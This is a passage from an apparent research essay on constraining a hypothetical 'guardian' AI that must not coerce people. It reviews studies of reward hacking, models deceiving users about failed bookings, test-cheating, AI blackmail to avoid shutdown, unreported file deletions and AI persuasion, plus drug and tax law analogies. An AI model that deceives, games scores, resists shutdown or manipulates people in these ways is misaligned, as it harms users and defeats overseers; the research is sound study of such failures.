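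A path-specific objective gives the AI no credit for results it reaches by way of the delicate state. Write Z for the delicate state, a for the action under consideration and ā for a default action. The score of a is

U(a, Z(ā)),

the utility that would follow if the AI did a while Z developed as it would have done under ā. (Choosing the default action is a difficult problem of its own.)

The main example is an AI that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes so long that the ice cream is worth only 1 point on arrival. The short path is worth 10 points, but someone is standing on it, next to a river.

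| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 point | 1 point |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | 10 points |
| Push the person | 0 points, and the person falls into the river | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and gets 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and score each plan as if the person had not moved. The short path is then worth nothing even after a push, so the agent takes the long path and gets 1 point. A penalty of 11 points for pushing would also lead the agent to take the long path, but only because the designers thought of pushing. Their scoring method, a path-specific objective, also removes the gain from tricking the person into the river or paying them to jump.

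The objective doesn't make the agent careful about the person, though. If the agent pushes them by accident, or they fall in for some other reason, it takes the short path and collects the 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues often consider this desirable, since the agent adapts to events without using the person as a means. But the objective gives the agent no reason to avoid a push that is a side effect of something else. A guardian built this way might change people's minds without setting out to, and would then use the result.

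### Slower drift and the need for stability

Farquhar and colleagues found side effects of this kind when they simulated a content recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The system got a point for each click, and at regular intervals its best versions replaced the worst. In the simulation, people became more interested in whatever they saw. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but left the system free to win users' loyalty with good recommendations.

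The experiments used three assumptions about how preferences would have developed otherwise: that they would have stayed the same, that they would have followed random recommendations, or that each user's favourite topic would have become slightly more popular with that user at each step. All three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they repeatedly showed people the same topics.

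Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and are pulled in many directions by others. They acknowledge that stability is hard to prove, although a single counterexample can disprove it.

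The assumption looks weaker for a guardian. People's beliefs have withstood pressure from many conflicting sources of roughly human ability, but a guardian would be a single source whose side effects could push everyone in the same direction at once.

Side effects can also look like manipulation. Armstrong and Gorman describe a mobile game whose AI matches a new player with a stronger opponent carrying an expensive sword. The new player loses, concludes that the opponent won because of the sword, and buys one. Designers might stop giving the AI credit for changing the player's opinion of the sword, but still give it credit for what the player learns about the game. But the same match may do both, and if the two effects usually occur together, the AI can end up acting as if it were trying to change the player's opinion.

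Suppose a director's fear is delicate but her knowledge of the hazards is not. If the films that teach directors most about accidents are also the most frightening, the guardian will show her the frightening ones. In reply to Armstrong and Gorman, the researchers who developed the diagrams agreed that a variable can be free of control incentives and still change as a side effect. They renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer.

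### A guardian with nothing to gain

In a diagram of the 100 laboratories, the guardian's letter affects what the directors believe, which affects what they decide and therefore how many experiments take place. If the designers treat the directors' decisions as delicate, every letter, offer and ticked box is scored as if 60 laboratories still went ahead. The guardian then gains no more from warning about the cracked valve than from saying nothing, so it stays silent if writing the warning has any downside for it.

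*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) reports this result in a small game. One player sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a signal, and the other player bets on the number. The signaller gets points only by affecting the bet. It usually does well when the bet is right, but in one round in ten it does better if the bet is wrong in a particular way. With ordinary training, the signaller learned to deceive the other player in those rounds. With a path-specific objective, it learned nothing because every signal had the same value, so the other player could not learn anything about the number from its signals.

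Sahbane and colleagues had more success with shielding, a method that checks each new strategy for deception and adopts it only if it passes. The shielded signaller learned to report the number truthfully. But shielding brings back the list of banned means, and it needs a definition of deception, a safe strategy to start from, and a check of every possible situation. Checking every situation is easy in a game with three numbers and probably impossible for a guardian.

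An idle guardian may be better than one that turns to force. The illustrative wording removes credit only for results achieved by influencing people's decisions, and a guardian can also reduce the number of experiments by jamming the laboratories' equipment. The directors would still decide to go ahead, but the equipment would not work. A clause against coercion pushes a guardian from force towards persuasion, and this wording, on its own, would push it back towards force. The wording therefore needs to be paired with a ban on force, and the guardian would have a reason to look for gaps in that ban.

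Designers could give the guardian more to do by treating only some human states as delicate. The table shows which acts would then earn it credit.

| What the designers treat as delicate | A letter with true evidence | Novels that reduce a director's taste for risk | "Postpone" already ticked | Jammed equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes | Credit | No credit | Credit | Credit |
| Beliefs and tastes | No credit | No credit | Credit | Credit |
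| Decisions | No credit | No credit | No credit | Credit |

Protecting only tastes keeps the useful letter but also gives the guardian credit for the ticked box and for a letter full of lies. No row separates the true letter from the false one, because both work by changing beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what is delicate "a complicated ethical decision", and for a guardian that choice raises much the same disagreements as the wording of a clause.

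The method is also hard to carry out. Someone has to observe the directors' beliefs and estimate how they would have developed under the default action. Beyond a single step, the designers generally cannot measure the path-specific effect by experiment, so they would need a simulation or further assumptions. The guardian might be the only party able to simulate 100 directors well.

Even a perfect estimate could lead to bad results. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one, he would hate it. An assistant that judges its work by the preferences Derek would have had without it will urge him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however miserable he gets. The paper also compares eight possible goals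 for an AI that can change people's preferences, including one that resembles the path-specific objective. Each one either allows influence that people would object to or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

### Rewarding approval or prediction

More recent proposals try to keep the AI useful by changing what it is rewarded for. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) returns to something like Christiano's approval agents. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI learns from the rewards that follow its actions, including rewards that come much later. Under MONA, it learns only from the immediate reward for each action, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Later outcomes don't affect that reward, so the AI has no incentive to control them, and it learns long plans only where the overseer can see their point.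 In one test, an AI trained with MONA stopped writing trivially easy checks for its own code.

A guardian trained like this would propose a letter to the laboratories, and a panel would rate the letter before anyone sent it. The guardian would get the same score whether 60 laboratories went ahead or 12. The panel could approve warnings and reject ticked boxes, so the guardian could still act. But the MONA paper notes that the AI still has an incentive to manipulate whoever approves its actions, so the guardian would have a reason to manipulate the panel instead of the directors. It would also fail to learn good strategies that the panel couldn't understand, which would make it less valuable, because it could prevent only the catastrophes its overseers already know how to prevent.

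*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. It learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers never reward or select a version because of what happened after it gave an answer. That restriction matters even for a system that aims only for accuracy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an AI that maximized its accuracy over the long term might try to make the world more predictable.

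Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data equally well, at any level of fit, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. With invented figures, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R and C are small but don't measure them. Their main argument is that serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that nothing in training favors these. The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

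A guardian would be such an agent. The predictor could estimate how many directors would postpone after reading a letter, but something else would have to decide whether to send it. Bengio and colleagues leave such decisions to separate software with explicit criteria that people can audit.

Some forecasts also influence people by themselves. Suppose a published forecast of 20 experiments would alarm the directors of 40 of the 60 laboratories into dropping out, while a forecast of 50 would reassure all but 10 directors. Either forecast would come true. The predictor gains nothing from the choice between them, so the separate software has to make it, and its criteria amount to a rule about how far to influence the directors.

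## Whether blocked optimizers move to the nearest permitted method

Yudkowsky claimed that an AI blocked from using one method will move to the most similar method still open to it. He was reasoning about hypothetical machines, but since 2024 several research groups have trained language models under conditions close enough to the ones he described to test the claim. Lawmakers had already spent decades learning how people respond when a government bans drugs and tax schemes one at a time.

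### A booking assistant with a broken tool

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave the first close demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already behaved safely in nearly all their tests, and trained it further on the approval of users simulated by another language model, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, they labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the model on these labels.

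| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something they already wanted to do, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage them, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking flights, hotels, restaurants or events | Hearing nothing about an error (the booking tool always failed, and users could not see this) | To say the booking had succeeded, talk them out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
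| Advice on a harmful first step, such as trying cigarettes | Having taken the step, which put them in a good mood | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more of them took it |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users easy to please in this way. Even when these users were 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognize them from notes about their character, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else sound advice. A random sample of its conversations would have shown an inspector hardly anything wrong.

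As one of two remedies, the researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was.

A separate language model also judged the conversations and removed harmful ones before they could count as a thumbs-up. This often reduced the harm, though no version of the judge worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the model being trained stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users who changed their minds never found out that the booking tool was broken.

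This is substitution, and it closely resembles the Arbital example in which an AI barred from giving people heroin gives them cocaine instead. However, the model was already steering people away from booking before the filter was added. This was one of its three tactics, and it became the main one once the filter had removed the lies, as Yudkowsky's account of penalties predicts.

It is less clear that the model moved to a *permitted* method. The judge's instructions were to reject harmful behaviour in general, but it failed to recognize steering as harmful. So the model moved to the nearest method that the judge overlooked. A guardian's designers would have to deal with methods that the rules permit as well as methods that the judge misses, and a better judge would help only with the second.

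When the researchers had a model from the therapy setting write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. In one case, it reasoned that a man needed methamphetamine to keep his job. The instructions pressed the model hard to state its motives, and the motives it stated may not be what drives its answers. For the same reason, a guardian's claim to be benevolent would be weak evidence, even if it sounded sincere.

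The study has limits. The largest model tested, Google's Gemma-2 27B, had 27 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. The users were simulated, whereas *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined how models affect real people. The study's booking tool failed every time, which no real one does, and conversations ran for only one or two turns because longer training was unstable. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does, and that a few gullible users are enough for it to happen. They also point to a study from the same period in which models trained on real people's ratings learned to mislead those people. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that OpenAI has since disclosed a link between learning from user feedback and sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with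 them. Sycophancy is a milder fault than lying about a flight, but OpenAI found it in a product with real users.

### Blocking one way to cheat

Programming offers a cleaner test, because researchers can identify and count the tricks a model uses. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) gave coding-contest problems to a 14-billion-parameter model and scored its programs by the share of tests they passed. They left three weaknesses in the tests. A program could return an object that counts as equal to any answer, end the run early with a success signal, or alter the file that controls how the tests run.

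At first the model mostly solved the problems. Later in training, the share of programs that cheated rose to about 65 per cent, and the pass rate on a complete set of tests fell from a peak of 49 per cent to 12 per cent. In one late example, the model wrote that its program did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it. When the researchers blocked some tricks, the model switched to whichever one still earned points.

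Beigi and colleagues also switched the reward partway through training to one based on the complete tests, so that only correct programs received it. Open cheating subsided, but the model could still explain how to exploit the flawed tests and soon resumed cheating when the researchers restored them. This somewhat supports the view that designers should change an AI's incentives and not just list what it may not do. It also suggests that this remedy works only while the new reward is in place.

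Bans worked better in two other experiments. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers applied a flat penalty whenever they detected cheating by a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to cheat. Cheating stayed below 20 per cent, and the model's real performance recovered and kept improving. The testbed records real performance separately from the score, so cheating there is much easier to detect than indirect influence such as a gentle remark about the weather in New York.

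Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated the very process that Yudkowsky expected to fail. They trained one model to write counselling replies and another to write stories, and scored the results with a system that imitates human preferences. Every five training steps, a larger model read 32 recent replies, looked for bad habits that the scoring system seemed to reward, and added at most one new penalty to a list. A judge then deducted half a point for each listed habit it found in a reply:

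training score = preference score − 0.5 × (number of listed habits).

Quality on a separate benchmark kept improving for much longer with the list than without it. Without the list, quality eventually fell even as the preference score kept rising. In counselling, the final replies averaged fewer than two of the bad habits with the list and more than four without it.

The details of the counselling run suggest that a list of penalties is hard to finish. The run produced 20 penalties, and the set of active ones tended to grow because the most common habits never quite disappeared. Without penalties, the habit of beginning replies with "Okay" spread from almost none of the replies to about 60 per cent. With the list in force, it spread just as fast until a penalty explicitly targeted it. Evidently, the earlier penalties had not taught the model to avoid verbal tics in general. The patches kept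 up because the patcher could read the model's output every few steps and understand what was wrong with it. People supervising a guardian would not be able to do either for long.

These were all fairly small models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six frontier models, with more than 20,000 agents in all, that tested whether agents copy cheats from one another. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. These agents kept using the rejected method rather than moving to a substitute. Rejecting one case is a weaker signal than a rule, but people often learn a rule's limits from such rejections.

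### Training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to teach an AI why to avoid certain actions as well as which ones to avoid. Anthropic had found that in fictional tests its Claude models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced misconduct, averaged over three tests, only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, misconduct fell to about 3 per cent, and with a larger set of these examples it fell to about 1 per cent.

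A worse drawback of training on test-like cases was that it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had learned to handle a particular kind of scenario, much as Baldo and colleagues' model learned to drop a particular word.

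Other training material generalized better. Examples in which the user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice worked as well on the test as the larger set of test-like cases, with about a twenty-eighth as much data. They also gave the best overall result on the audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, though none of the material was about blackmail. The gains also lasted through a later round of trial-and-error training.

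Yudkowsky doubted that an AI would grasp the point of a prohibition from a few patches. These results suggest that a language model can partly grasp the point if its training includes an explanation, perhaps because it has already read a lot of human moral argument. A guardian trained this way might see that a ticked "postpone" box is objectionable for much the same reason as a lie.

But the models in this study gained nothing by blackmailing people, whereas Williams and colleagues' model did gain by misleading them, as would a guardian whose score rises whenever a laboratory gives up its experiment. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to cheat in training that encourages cheating. Nobody has yet shown whether a model that had learned the reasons for a rule would still learn to get round it if it then earned points for doing so.

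Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how 20 models behaved on 25 tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and overstepping a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, while three of Google's models cheated in 8.0, 18.6 and 62.8 per cent.

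The test does not block one method and watch for another, so it provides little evidence about substitution itself. It does show how much capable systems vary in their tendency to exploit gaps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports a similar result from tests of hacking skill. Every model the institute checked tried to cheat some of the time, but more capable models did not clearly do so more often, and the institute thinks that training methods explain much of the difference. This is encouraging for designers, but even a low rate of cheating can add up over many decisions. A guardian that cheated in 0.8 per cent of a million decisions would do so 8,000 times.

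### Lists of drugs

Drug law has tried both a list of named things and a ban on an effect, the two wordings that matter most here. For most of the twentieth century, governments banned substances by listing them. A chemist could then alter a molecule slightly and sell the result lawfully until the government added it to the list. Britain banned mephedrone, a stimulant sold online as plant food, in April 2010. Dealers promptly advertised a legal replacement, naphyrone, under the name NRG-1, and the government banned that in July.

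The EU's drugs agency recorded 24 substances reported in Europe for the first time in 2009 and 101 in 2014. Some of the rise may reflect better detection, but two a week was more than any legislature could examine properly. In the mephedrone case, though, some sellers changed only the label. Chemists who tested packets sold as NRG-1 found that many contained mephedrone or other drugs already under the ban.

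The United States tried to close the gap with the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, which treats a substance meant for human consumption as a banned drug if it meets two conditions. Its chemical structure must be substantially similar to that of a drug on the two strictest schedules, and its effect must also be substantially similar, or the seller must claim or intend that it is. This test works like the phrase "or similar means", which drafters might add to a guardian's list of banned methods. Sellers responded by printing "not for human consumption" on the packet. Chemists disagreed in court about what makes two molecules substantially similar, and in 1992 a federal judge in Colorado held the Act too vague to apply to one drug, alphaethyltryptamine. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must prove the seller knew either that the law controlled the substance or what features made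 it an analogue.

Bans on a whole chemical family have worked better within that family. In 2018, the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned all substances related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid, by describing their shared structure. According to the Government Accountability Office, police and customs encounters with fentanyl-related substances not already listed by name fell by almost 90 per cent between 2016–17 and 2018–19. In the following years, nitazenes spread through the illegal market. These are also opioids, some stronger than fentanyl, but their structure is different enough to fall outside the ban.

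### A ban on the effect of a drug

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines substances by their effect rather than by their chemical similarity to other drugs. It bans the production and supply of any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. On its own, this definition would cover tea, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines. Possessing a substance for one's own use remains legal outside prison.

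The Home Office reported in its 2018 evaluation that open sale had largely ended and that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs. Among people aged 16 to 24 in England and Wales, the share who had used a new psychoactive substance in the past year fell from 2.6 per cent in the year before the Act to 1.2 per cent in the year after. But street dealers took over much of the trade, and use remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners.

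The evaluation compared outcomes before and after the Act without a similar country as a control, so it cannot show how much of the decline the Act caused. The number of new substances reported in Europe was already falling in 2015, when it was 98, and it dropped to 66 in 2016 and 51 in 2017. A British law can hardly explain a decline across Europe, and China, where many of the chemicals came from, had banned more than a hundred of them in October 2015.

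Still, the shops are the best evidence in drug law for an effect-based clause. Their owners had kept switching products to stay within the law, and once the law banned drugs by their effect, they had no legal drug to switch to. The dealers who replaced them had never cared about staying within the law. A guardian that reliably obeys its clause but looks for gaps in it resembles the shopkeepers.

Disputes about the Act moved from the ban to its exemptions. In 2017, prosecutions over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed because hospitals use the gas, so it seemed to count as a medicine. Later that year, the Court of Appeal ruled that canisters sold for parties were not medicines. A guardian under an effect-based clause would have a similar reason to describe its influence as a safety warning or as advice somebody had asked for.

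### Wages in gold

The same thing happened in British tax law. Employers once owed national insurance contributions on cash wages but not on many payments in kind, so some paid bonuses in gold bars, which staff could sell at once. When the government closed that gap, advisers moved on to other goods, including fine wine and oriental carpets. In December 2004, the government announced that it would close any future scheme of this kind, whatever its form, with effect from that day.

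The Finance Act 2013 then added a general anti-abuse rule. It applies to arrangements that have a tax advantage as one of their main purposes, if entering into them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The rule therefore does not apply to a scheme that a reasonable person could defend, even if others would disagree. The tax authority must ask an independent panel for an opinion before using the rule, but it does not have to follow the panel's advice. The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, went against the taxpayers in a case about employees paid in gold.

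The rule resembles a manner-based clause more than a ban on effects, because it leaves people free to pay less tax but limits how they do so. It also shows that a vague standard works only if someone independent judges each case and the person being judged accepts the result. It is hard to say how much avoidance the rule has prevented, because Parliament introduced other measures in the same years, including tougher penalties and stricter duties to disclose schemes.

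### Drug sellers, taxpayers and guardians

A guardian would share the features that made substitution so common in these cases. The seller still wanted money after each ban, and the guardian would still want fewer experiments. Chemistry and accountancy offer a vast number of options, and there are also a vast number of ways to change a person's mind. In each case, the people writing the rules also knew less about which method would be tried next than the people subject to them.

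When mephedrone became illegal, some sellers probably retired and others took their customers, so the market could move to a substitute even if no individual seller looked for one. A lone guardian has no competitors to replace it if it follows the spirit of its clause. The history of drug law therefore overstates how often a single agent would search for a gap in its rules. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant is better evidence on that point, because the same model switched from one method to another.

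Deterrence also works differently for a guardian AI than for a drug dealer. A dealer who is unsure whether a new powder counts as an illegal analogue risks prison if he guesses wrong, so he has a reason to avoid borderline cases. A guardian has no such reason unless its designers build one in. It would also be far better than any dealer at judging exactly what is permitted, and it could try far more variations than the whole drug trade, in much less time.

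Courts and tax authorities, however, can often correct a mistake afterwards. If a scheme turns out to be abusive, the tax authority recovers the money and the taxpayer ends up roughly where the law intended. Suppose a panel ruled that the guardian had used an abusive method to talk 48 laboratories out of their experiment. The panel could tell the laboratories' directors what had happened and invite them to decide again, but the directors would still be relying on opinions the guardian had given them.

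## Whether people stay free when a far more capable mind persuades them

A guardian barred from using force can still persuade, and people disagree about whether this is a failure of the non-interference clause or what the clause is meant to allow. Suppose the guardian writes to a director about a crack in her valve, and she postpones her experiment because of the letter. On what might be called the reasons view, she is as free as before, because she could examine the guardian's reasons and reject them. On the gap view, if the guardian is far enough above her in ability, the guardian chose the outcome, not her.

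The reasons view starts from the fact that an argument's quality doesn't depend on how clever its author is. If a mediocre engineer had sent the same letter, it would have given the director the same reason to postpone, and nobody would say the engineer had taken away the director's freedom. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle describes the democratic ideal as people yielding to the "unforced force of the better argument", but adds that this works only if they can consider reliable information about many positions.

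*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* supports the gap view with the analogy of an intelligent adult who convinces a child to do something against the child's interests. The adult doesn't need to threaten the child and may not need to lie. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) similarly argues that in conversation, an AI can pick the facts that suit it from an almost unlimited stock, faster than anyone can check them.

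Suppose a guardian AI writes a truthful letter that persuades a director to postpone a project because of a cracked valve. Whether she decided freely depends largely on whether the guardian could have written an equally truthful letter that persuaded her to go ahead. If it could have, her decision depended on the guardian's goal and hardly at all on the valve. If any honest account of the crack would have led her to postpone, the guardian only informed her. Researchers can test this by having one AI argue both sides.

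Some defenders of the reasons view would reject the test. A persuasive doctor could perhaps have talked a patient out of an operation he needed, but if she told him the truth and he agreed to the operation, most people would say he chose freely. Republican political theorists such as Philip Pettit, by contrast, think power can make people unfree even when it isn't used. They argue that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could change his mind. The patient can at least get a second opinion, which may be harder to find when the first comes from a guardian AI.

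### Facts and the number of them

The best evidence for the reasons view comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. In most conditions an AI argued against the theory, and the researchers removed possible causes of its success one at a time. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made little difference, as did presenting the exchange as a debate, halving the length of the replies, or replacing the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or argument.

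So people were not simply deferring to a machine they thought was neutral, and Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might be as persuasive if they could supply comparable evidence. But people do discount some persuaders. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that an AI loses influence when people think it is politically biased. In the experiment where an interface flagged a chatbot's tactics, the warnings removed most of the effect, though they told people that the chatbot had a harmful aim, not just that it was trying to persuade them.

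Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also found that facts matter most, this time in politics. They had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 issues. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Models told to appeal to people's moral values moved opinions less than either. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

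Fitting the argument to the individual added less than a point. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites conflicting evidence from a study of 900 people, in which GPT-4, given personal details, had 81.2 per cent higher odds of persuading them than a human without such details. The value of facts may also vary between models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found no overall benefit from telling models to use information, though doing so helped Claude Sonnet 4.

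In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's claims were not always true. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to use information and 78 per cent otherwise. The researchers estimated that an AI with every setting at its most persuasive would move opinions by about 16 points, or 26 among people who started out opposed, while getting nearly 30 per cent of its claims wrong. But the errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a model to invent evidence, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. In cases like these, a ban on lies would therefore do little to reduce a guardian's influence.

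Hause Lin and colleagues tested the same kind of persuasion on voters. Before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot exchanged three rounds of messages with each of more than 2,300 Americans (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). One of the researchers told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Smithsonian Magazine reports shifts of about ten points in later experiments in Canada and Poland. About a third of the American effect remained a month later. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The models had instructions to stay factual, but those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, so the instructions did not guarantee that the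 arguments for each side would be equally reliable.

### AI against champion debaters

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said in February that AI-generated content could be as persuasive as human writing in experiments. By June, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research, but the AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than they did. After 43 of them had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said in their place, the gap was still about four points.

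When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. It normally wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits reduced its factual claims per conversation from 37 to about 12. Current AI therefore seems to win by saying more, like a very fast debater rather than an adult persuading a child. Drafters could limit how much a guardian may say and how quickly, but a guardian that was much better at choosing its 12 claims might still win.

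The reasons view depends on people being able to examine what they hear, but participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether people felt it had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could have checked the claims in principle, but a conversation typically lasted only 14 minutes.

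The AI also influenced donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Most of the AI's influence faded. Between five and ten months after the political conversations, its effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. This is somewhat reassuring for voters, who can vote differently at the next election, but less so for a director who has already dismantled her experiment.

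### A ban on manipulative cues

Drafters might allow a guardian to persuade people as long as it avoids manipulative techniques. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* gives an idea of how much that restriction would achieve. Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants stated a view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either talked with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards with arguments that favoured one side. The model had a covert goal in every conversation. In one condition, the researchers told it to pursue that goal with manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

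The researchers counted cues only for public policy, where they appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's responses when it was told to use them and in 8.8 per cent when it was not. The extra cues had uneven results.

| Subject | AI with only a covert goal, compared with the cards | AI told to use cues, compared with AI with only a covert goal |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed more beliefs and got more people to agree to sign a petition | No significant difference |
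| Finance | Changed more beliefs and got more people to invest a bonus | Strengthened more people's existing leanings, but did not win over significantly more opponents or get more people to invest |
| Health | Strengthened fewer people's existing leanings | Won over more opponents |

A ban on these cues might therefore have protected some people in the health experiment, but it probably would have barely changed the AI's influence on public policy views. The comparison is imperfect because the model used some cues even without instructions. Akbulut and colleagues also found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other people and sowing doubt about the person's surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations, but if they reflect cause and effect, a guardian trying to persuade people would already have reason to avoid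 fear and guilt, and banning those appeals would not make it less persuasive.

The ban would also let the AI keep its covert goal, choose which facts to mention, and mention a great many of them.

### One AI on both sides

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came close to testing whether a persuader can get either answer in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. Nearly all the theories were false, so on average people's beliefs followed the AI's instructions and not the evidence.

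The researchers then told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, which gave the truth an advantage. It lowered belief in the theory by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't try, and often argued against the theory as it laid out the facts. In the rest, it kept 64 per cent of its unrestricted effect, mainly by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so it could still mislead people without lying.

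Corrections worked well. When a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims immediately afterwards, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. In the fourth experiment, where the AI was allowed to invent evidence for either side, corrections after a debunking conversation did not reverse the drop in belief. This supports the reasons view, provided someone who knows what the first speaker got wrong has a chance to reply.

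### Truthful reports designed to stop experiments

How far selection alone can persuade is partly a mathematical question. *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow, considers a prosecutor who must report honestly to a perfectly rational judge. The judge initially believes there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor can still raise the chance of conviction because he chooses which investigation to carry out.

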